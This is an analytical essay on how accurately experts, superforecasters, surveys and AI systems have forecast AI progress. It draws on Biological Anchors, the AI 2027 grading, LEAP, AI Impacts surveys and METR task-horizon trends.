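Using the base rate as the naive forecast adapts Galbraith's measure of forecast content to these figures. At 25 years, the nuclear experts' squared error was about half that of the base rate. The border experts' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at five and ten years but only 12% lower at 25 years, so they had lost most of their advantage by then. Non-experts did as well as experts on borders and worse on nuclear weapons. The stated probabilities were close to the actual frequencies in both fields.

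Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing quantities to give the forecasters a fair chance. Only three countries on the nuclear list changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the group measured how well forecasters separated countries that changed from those that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 25 years, nuclear specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. The researchers' best guess was that the forecasters were unusually good and most of the questions were fairly easy. These results show that 25-year forecasts can be useful for some subjects, but not that AI is one of them, because AI capability changes much faster than borders do.

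On average, the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. The experts scored better because no such attack happened, but they would have scored worse if one had. Similarly, a period without a major break in AI progress would favour forecasters who had dismissed the possibility, whether or not they had good reasons.

### What vague forecasts leave unknown

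Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed the older evidence in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had commissioned Mullins's study, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from that evidence. Many forecasts were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast said that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, but wide access could mean thousands of users or billions, and the internet reached those numbers in different decades. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check.

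Even the clear forecasts rarely came with probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration, and most had no naive forecast from the same time to compare them with. Mullins concluded that forecasts at every lead time beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser didn't find Mullins's model of guessing convincing. He added that forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, because hardly anyone planned to check.

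Success rates like Mullins's therefore can't establish how far ahead forecasts can be trusted. The old forecasts mostly don't show whether long-range forecasting is possible, though Tetlock and colleagues' data is a rare exception.

### Early predictions of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common prediction was that it was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts contradicted one another, and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed.

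The often-cited comparison between experts and non-experts should be dropped as evidence that AI researchers know nothing special about timelines. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced its result to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The error does not affect the disagreement among experts, which is wide enough that most of them must be wrong by many years, whatever the true date.

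Armstrong, Sotala and a colleague later studied five famous AI predictions, including those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field, and of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In his summary of *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong listed several lessons, including that experts are overconfident and that models are better than expert judgement. Models have the advantage that their assumptions are explicit, so others can later check which ones failed.

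### How one driver misled Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020, was among the most influential AI forecasts of its time. Her model starts with the amount of computation needed to train a transformative AI using 2020 methods. Nobody knew this amount, so she made several estimates based on biology, for example by assuming that the AI would need about as much computing capacity as a human brain, and took their weighted average. The largest training run by then, for OpenAI's GPT-3, had used about 10²³ operations.

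Cotra next estimated when effective compute would reach the required amount. She expected spending on training to rise, computation to get cheaper, and better algorithms to achieve more with each operation. Together these trends determined how fast effective compute would grow. She let the inputs vary and arrived at a median date in the early 2050s.

In 2025 John Crox checked Cotra's growth rates against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the following years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the results. Cotra had been close on both spending and hardware prices, even though she made her forecast before the boom in data-centre construction. She had left out the extra compute from longer training runs. With that included, compute grew about 3.6-fold a year. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at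 about 30% a year. The measured rate was about 200%, a threefold improvement every year.

Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% annual growth multiplies it by 243. Cotra's assumption therefore underestimated efficiency in 2025 by a factor of about 65.

How much this error shifts the forecast date depends on the other drivers. Suppose transformative AI needed 10¹² times the effective compute available in 2020. If compute grew 3.6-fold a year throughout, the wait would be 18 years with Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress and just under 12 with the measured one. The difference is only about six years because fast growth in compute would account for most of the progress in either case.

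Spending can't multiply at that pace indefinitely. Suppose growth in compute falls to 1.4-fold a year after 2030. If algorithms improve at 30% a year, developers would have covered less than seven of the 12 factors of ten by then, and the rest would take another 20 years, until about 2050. If algorithms improve threefold a year, developers would have covered more than ten by 2030 and would finish in about 2033. Misjudging the rate of algorithmic progress would therefore move the forecast by nearly two decades, because algorithms matter most once growth in compute slows.

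Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which measured how much computation successive image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012. That amount had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI, which nobody had yet built.

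Cotra adjusted in the wrong direction, but the estimate she started from accounts for more of the error. Using 68% without adjustment would have closed only about three tenths of the gap between 30% and 200% on a logarithmic scale. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the rest to the choice of task. Estimates of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and hard tasks at the frontier. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. If this explanation is right, Cotra's forecast went wrong without any break in the trend, because her starting rate didn't describe frontier models. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year would make her error even larger.

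Cotra had also left out research feedback. When Tom Davidson added it to a revised model in 2023, the median moved from 2053 to 2043. The 2053 median hasn't yet been proved wrong, since it allows for earlier or later arrival. But Crox could score the drivers after five years, long before anyone could score the date. This is a strong reason for forecasters to publish the growth rates behind a date as well as the date.

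### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made the opposite error and predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened. It expressed the results as a pace multiplier, where 1 means progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

The simplest way to calculate such a multiplier is to divide the actual gain by the predicted gain. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, which gives a pace of about 0.2. Another way is to divide the predicted time by the actual time. The scenario predicted that OpenAI's valuation would rise from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. It reached $500 billion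 in October, after six months instead of two, which gives a pace of about a third. The company's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the measures into an overall pace of about 65%. Grouping predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating each separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They considered the grouped figures more informative. In July 2026, with more data, their preliminary estimate rose to about 75%.

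The result also depends on which forecast they score. METR's task time horizon at 80% success had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in their originally published graph, which contained an error. The choice of test can also matter a lot. Naam's much harsher verdict on the scenario's task lengths was based on tasks inside AI companies.

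A pace below 1 was to be expected. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, which one of the scenario's co-authors wrote for Astral Codex Ten, the team saw the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. When it appeared, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, was 2028, and other team members had later medians.

Dividing each lead time by the pace gives the new dates. The scenario's year of explosive progress, 2027, began 21 months after publication and ended 33 months after it. At a pace of 0.65, these lead times become 32 and 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 0.75, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow. After allowing for this, they moved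 the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

One year's pace is weak evidence about later years for two further reasons. First, if AI progress is as noisy as Farmer and Lafond's relation suggests, the standard deviation of one year's gain is about three quarters of the average gain, so a pace of 0.65 is less than half a standard deviation below 1. Averaging many measures removes only some of this noise, because the same few models determine most of the measures. Second, the scenario's boldest claims are about research feedback in 2027. Most of the predictions for 2025 could have come true even if that feedback never became strong, and it could still become strong after a slow 2025.

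Cotra's error in the growth rate was about as large as the one in *AI 2027*. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, effective compute grows about 65% as fast on a logarithmic scale under her estimate of algorithmic progress as under the measured rate. But her forecast reached more than 30 years ahead and *AI 2027* less than three, so an error of this size can move her date by decades and the date in *AI 2027* by a year or two.

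### Which forecasts people score, and who scores them

The scored forecasts are an unusual sample of all forecasts. Mullins's team could verify only 57% of the forecasts they judged clear enough to assess, and 152 of the verified forecasts (35%) had succeeded. The success rate would be 20% if every unverified forecast had failed and 63% if every one had succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but the uncertainty from the missing outcomes is larger than the differences in success rate between lead times.

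Forecasters can also miss developments. Kott and Perconti counted predicted technologies that failed to appear, but not important ones that appeared without anyone predicting them. They described this omission as perhaps a far deeper limitation than the difficulty of judging the forecasts. For AI, such a count could leave out the most important failures, since someone whose published predictions all came true might still have missed the reasoning models of 2024.

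People are also more likely to notice a forecast after it succeeds. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post from 2021, became well known because much of it came true. It wrongly predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, among other clear errors, but it anticipated a good deal about chatbots before ChatGPT existed. Judging how much skill this shows would require knowing how many similar posts from 2021 turned out wrong and were forgotten. The bias can also make forecasters look worse. Armstrong and Sotala's database seems to have counted a 1970s survey of computer scientists as a single prediction, although most respondents expected human-level AI to arrive after 2014. Counting each respondent would have made the early record look less overoptimistic.

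Many scorers have a stake in the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, although they published a spreadsheet of every prediction so that others could check the grades. Kott and Perconti worked for the Army's research laboratory, and all ten of their judges were Army employees. The forecasts they assessed scored 76% on average, and 81% were at least half right. A third measure, 89%, counted a forecast as correct if its field had advanced and was still attracting research, even if the predicted system didn't exist. Kott and Perconti summarised the record as "76% or better" in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025).

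Announcing the scoring in advance removes some of these problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel on 1 January 2018. In *predictions scorecard*, Brooks (2019) promised to review them every year until 2050 without editing the original text. This keeps him from quietly dropping failed predictions, but he still decides which ones failed.

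## Surveys, superforecasters and expert panels scored against AI progress

Forecasting contests and expert panels also set their questions before the answers are known. Since 2021, several have asked people to forecast AI progress, usually by giving probabilities, and many of the outcomes are now known. Most of the forecasters expected less progress than occurred, but the size of the error varied widely by question and by who answered.

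### The early contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley offered prizes for predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best AI score was then 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3% (Steinhardt, *AI forecasting one year in*, 2022). On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level, they predicted 57.1% and the score was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was slower than they predicted only on a test of resistance to deliberately misleading images.

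The MATH record came out on the day the question closed, so the forecasters would have looked much better if the deadline had been one day earlier. Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, without that limit. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

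Some forecasts were more accurate the next year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, based partly on estimates of how much each likely improvement, such as larger models, would add. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters, who answered a month later, still missed badly on MMLU.

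The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who have exceptional records on geopolitical questions, and domain experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the participants assigned to four AI results that then happened, including one on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension.

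| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat a "no change" rule or simple trend extrapolation. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favour simple rules, so this is only weak evidence that extrapolation beats judgement on AI.

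### The LEAP panel

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as a mix of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, compared many of its forecasts with the outcomes. The institute's own reports confirm most of his findings but differ on a few points.

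FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days. The median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a central forecast of 90% or more. AI reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most, forecasting 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but his forecast was still more than three years too late.

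LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. A reader's comment on the institute's report put the number of problems at 15, which would make 33% five problems and 53% eight. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 points. Even so, both scores had already reached the median forecast for 2030.

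In April and May 2026, LEAP asked respondents to predict the longest task time horizon AI would reach at 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR reported on 8 May that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes. Todd counts the survey as a three-hour forecast that AI had already met in April. That is a little harsh, because the result exceeded only the public's median. But most of the gain that respondents expected by the end of the year was reported less than three weeks after the survey opened.

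Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which has mostly predicted events too early, forecast revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion for all frontier companies at the end of the year may be too high.

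### A survey that did better

One group did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people who had answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, around the start of 2025. Their median forecasts for the end of the year were close on most benchmarks. Most respondents had found the survey through X or the site's newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

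| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

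The large error was in revenue. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on outdated data for OpenAI, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. The outdated figure explains only part of the error, because tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, and revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

Outdated figures may have affected LEAP too. Murphy and colleagues asked panellists what share of US work hours AI would assist, and told them the current share was 2%. A later version of the study behind that figure put it at roughly 4%.

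### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. For the latest, in December 2024, it sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The sample probably contains too few people from frontier AI companies, which now publish less there.

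The surveys ask researchers when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical across the first three rounds, so new wording can't account for the forecast moving 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The researchers may have reacted slowly to earlier progress. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate 2019 survey, found that 49 researchers who had also answered in 2016 had not significantly changed their dates.

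Todd points to a much larger error in the December 2024 survey. The median forecast was that AI would solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems selected by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000, in about 2054. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

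LEAP put a similar question to 277 experts in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The middle half of the forecasts for 2030 ran from 10% to 50%. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that many panellists who gave low probabilities cited the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and award. They thought this made the earlier dates almost impossible however good AI became, so the 10% understates what some of them expected of AI itself.

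### How wording changes the answer

In the 2024 survey, the researchers' forecasts depended heavily on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they didn't give the same chance to the automation of every occupation until 2098. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the second date should not be 56 years later. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

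The form of the question also affects forecasts. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked half of the 2,778 respondents how probable a milestone was by given years, and the other half in what year its probability would reach given levels. *Forecasting AI Progress* found that this kind of choice affected the answers.

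Each respondent paired three years with probabilities, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through the three points. Someone who gives 10% for 10 years from now, 20% for 20 years and 35% for 40 years has not named a date for 50%, so that date depends on the shape of the curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement.

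LEAP has had similar difficulties. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but they had asked panellists to predict what their fellow panellists would say in 2030. An answer of 23% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance and that everyone will recognise it, or from someone who is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. The institute changed the wording of the result after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

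In the spring of 2026, LEAP's median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), in about 2057. LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work. The AI Impacts definition also covers physical tasks and should take longer to meet, yet its date is 15 years earlier. A single survey date is therefore uncertain by a decade or more, even without doubts about the respondents' forecasting ability.

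### Three different errors

Most of Todd's forecasts were too low, which he blames on two mistakes. One was expecting AI progress to slow to its earlier rate. Progress had been faster since 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two rates. This was a reasonable hedge at the time, much like averaging over short and long windows of data.

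A year later, LEAP's forecasts for the task time horizon stayed even closer to the old trend. At the long-run doubling time of 207 days, a horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 would grow to 3.5 hours by the end of the year, which was the superforecasters' median forecast. At METR's later estimate of 131 days, it would grow to 5.8 hours, close to Todd's prediction of six. METR measured both doubling times at 50% success, and the panellists may have reached their figures another way, but by then two years of data supported the faster rate.

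Todd's other mistake was to read percentage scores linearly. Steady progress raises a score slowly near zero and near the maximum, and faster in the middle. The logarithm of the odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), removes most of this distortion. A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to it and a rise from 10% to 20% adds 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. So if a score has just gone from 2% to 4%, a similar step should later take it from 10% to nearly 20%.

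LEAP's median forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro look as if the panel extrapolated in a straight line. The best models had solved one problem in 15, or about 7%, and the panel predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. The score would therefore rise seven points in the first year and about five a year afterwards. On the log-odds scale, progress would slow to a third of its initial pace. If it instead continued at the log-odds pace expected for 2026, the score in 2030 would be about 81%. Panellists might have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but a nearly straight line in percentage points is also what we would expect if they had overlooked the S-shape of the progress curve.

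Forecasters can correct both mistakes with better arithmetic, and Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he did so at the end of 2025. Failing to foresee a new kind of ability is harder to correct. AI had solved no Millennium Prize Problems before September 2026, so forecasters had no growth rate to extrapolate. They had to judge whether progress on problems with known answers would carry over to unsolved ones.

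Many of LEAP's doubters argued that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques, while the Millennium problems need new concepts. Some thought language models would need an entirely different design. Todd shared some of these doubts and gave only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. The optimists cited rising benchmark scores and a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems. The optimists were right, although they could not have predicted the year from either argument.

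### What forecasters got right

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that large effects have not appeared. In early 2025 he predicted that most of the economy would carry on much as before, even while AI improved quickly. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey thought 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Some of those with the highest forecasts had expected job losses to alarm people.

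Small economic effects were also the naive forecast, because GDP growth and employment rarely change much in a year or two. People who expected little from AI and people who expected rapid progress but slow adoption made the same correct prediction. The second group's success is more informative because they had to be right about both rapid progress, which would increase the effects, and slow adoption, which would limit them.

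Later economic forecasts will provide a better test. In 2026 Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about 2030. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, respondents expected moderate AI progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual GDP growth. Even with rapid progress, only the AI industry specialists expected growth above 4% a year.

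### Did errors grow with lead time?

Judging by the scored forecasts, lead time isn't the main problem. If it were, forecasts for the next few months would have been fairly accurate, and errors would have built up over the years.

| Forecast | Made | For | Median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task time horizon at 80% success, LEAP experts | Apr–May 2026 | End of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
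| MATH, Hypermind | Aug–Sept 2021 | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| FrontierMath, AI Digest survey | Around Jan 2025 | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, LEAP experts | Nov–Dec 2025 | 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| FrontierMath, LEAP experts | 2025 | 2030 | 75% | 94% by Sept 2026 |
| Major unsolved maths problem, AI Impacts survey | Dec 2024 | Date of first solution | 2054 | Sept 2026 |

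Some of the worst errors appeared within a year, and some within weeks. In mid-January 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) forecast the task time horizon at 50% success for the end of the year, and by early March the figure already looked clearly too low. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. Yet the AI Digest respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath a year ahead, and Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 were sound. At a lead time of about a year, accuracy depended more on the question and the forecaster than on a few extra months.

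These data can't show how much larger the errors get for forecasts five or ten years ahead. We can already see that a forecast for 2030 was too low, as with FrontierMath, but we can't yet know that one was too high. The long-range forecasts already settled in 2026 are therefore mostly ones that AI exceeded. Todd's list has this bias, and LEAP's forecasts for 2030 can't be tested fairly until then.

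Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that AI abilities rise together, so the many misses may amount to one large miss between 2022 and 2026, and forecasters should expect a return to normal. This is a good reason not to count the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro as independent failures, but it explains less well why similar errors recurred over several years. The MATH result came out in 2022, and LEAP's members had three years to adjust to it, as an efficient forecaster would have, before they made similar errors.

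LEAP's members have begun to adjust their forecasts. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 by 0.39 levels on a ten-level scale, and experts raised theirs by 0.20. The direction of their next revisions will show whether this was enough. In the persuasion tournament, accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risks by 2100, so accuracy so far can't be used to decide whom to trust about the distant future.

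### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters. The institute's ForecastBench scores them on a changing set of questions about the world. Harford reported in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that in the autumn of 2026 superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8 and the public 62.8. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found the professionals ahead by 0.26 points a question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 their lead had been 20 points.

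Trend extrapolation predicted AI's progress on ForecastBench better than superforecasters did. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extrapolated a linear trend and put parity with superforecasters about a year away. In February 2026, the superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would beat their score in 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The institute announced probable parity in July 2026, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The 2028 forecast hasn't strictly failed, because it was for AI to beat the superforecasters' score and not just match it, but it now looks late.

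None of this demonstrates skill at long range, because the questions in these contests usually have answers within months. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters distinguished events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. Matching superforecasters therefore implies forecasting further ahead than regular forecasters can, but the evidence covers less than a year.

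Researchers could test AI on old questions whose answers are now known, but the AI may have learned those answers in training. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's results and other studies, calls claims of human parity based on such tests unreliable. A fair test would need a capable model with no knowledge of recent decades. AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the institute tested them in about 2025. The experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten still rated AI systems below top superforecasters.

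The AI forecasters, like the superforecasters, have tended to underestimate AI progress. According to the institute's experts, telling the systems to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't solve this, because they then raise their estimates on every question about AI without working out what the assumption implies for each one.

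## Measured capability trends and the points where they changed

Forecasters who expected AI to return to its older, slower rate of progress underestimated its progress. The main alternative is to forecast from the faster recent rate, which has a short history and could also change. METR's task time horizons, Epoch AI's ECI and OpenAI's pretraining loss each track progress over several years. The first two sped up in 2024, when the loss was barely changing. The loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but the capability scores have shown no matching change so far.

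### How METR builds its series

Kwa and colleagues tested 12 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks. The tasks included a new set of very short ones, which let them measure models from before 2023. METR usually sets a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own checks of the task.

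Each AI system gets six independent attempts at every task, and reviewers check the successful attempts for cheating. A task must be one coherent piece of work, so METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

An exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so forecasters can't use a good exponential fit to predict when growth will level off.

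### What the two growth rates imply

A few of the figures Lee lists show the change of pace. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a task time horizon of four minutes, and o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024. That is 3.3 doublings in 21 months, or about one every six months. Fourteen months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, which is another 4.2 doublings, or one every three and a half months.

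Calculations from single models are noisy. Using all models since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time of about 129 days (95% interval: 104 to 158 days), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The doubling time for the trend since 2019 is 207 days.

The table extrapolates both rates to month-long tasks (167 hours, at 50% success). The starting points are METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and both ends of that estimate's confidence interval.

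| Task time horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 129 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (low end) | Late 2028 | Late 2027 |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | Spring 2028 | Mid-2027 |
| 66 hours (high end) | Late 2026 | Summer 2026 |

With the starting level set at its central estimate, the choice of rate moves the forecast date by about ten months. At the faster rate, uncertainty about the starting level moves the date by 16 months. In 2025 forecasters were mainly unsure which rate to extrapolate, but a year later they were also unsure how capable existing models were.

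### How long the 2024 break took to confirm

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's task time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. It linked both changes to reasoning models and to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks. But April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, so either the estimated date is imprecise or part of the cause came before those models.

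Confirming the break in the ECI, which Epoch AI dates to April 2024, took between 20 months and two years. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues saw faster growth but put little confidence in it. Epoch AI's estimate used scores up to December 2025, and its test of four metrics appeared in April 2026.

The random-walk model gives a rough idea of why. Suppose a forecaster knows the old growth rate exactly and has *m* years of data since the break. The new rate then has a standard error of σ/√*m*, where σ is one year's noise. A change of size δ exceeds two standard errors when

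*m* = (2σ/δ)²

When the doubling time falls from 207 days to 129, the growth rate in natural logarithms rises by 0.74 a year. If the series were as noisy as Farmer and Lafond's relation implies, its noise level σ would be about 0.95, and it would take more than six years to distinguish the change from noise. Detecting the change in two years requires σ to be about half as large, so AI progress may be steadier than that relation suggests. A change twice as large would be detectable in a quarter of the time.

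A forecaster who kept using the old rate while waiting for proof that it had changed would, after two years, have predicted a task time horizon less than a quarter of the actual one.

The same uncertainty returned in 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd asked whether Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos, broke from the post-2024 trend. Because benchmark results alone couldn't settle this, he also looked at revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of compute.

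### Epoch AI's test on four metrics

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well different curves would have predicted later results. It fits eight curves to each of four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's task time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The simplest curve is a straight line, and the steepest is a hyperbola. Another uses separate straight lines for reasoning models and for all other models.

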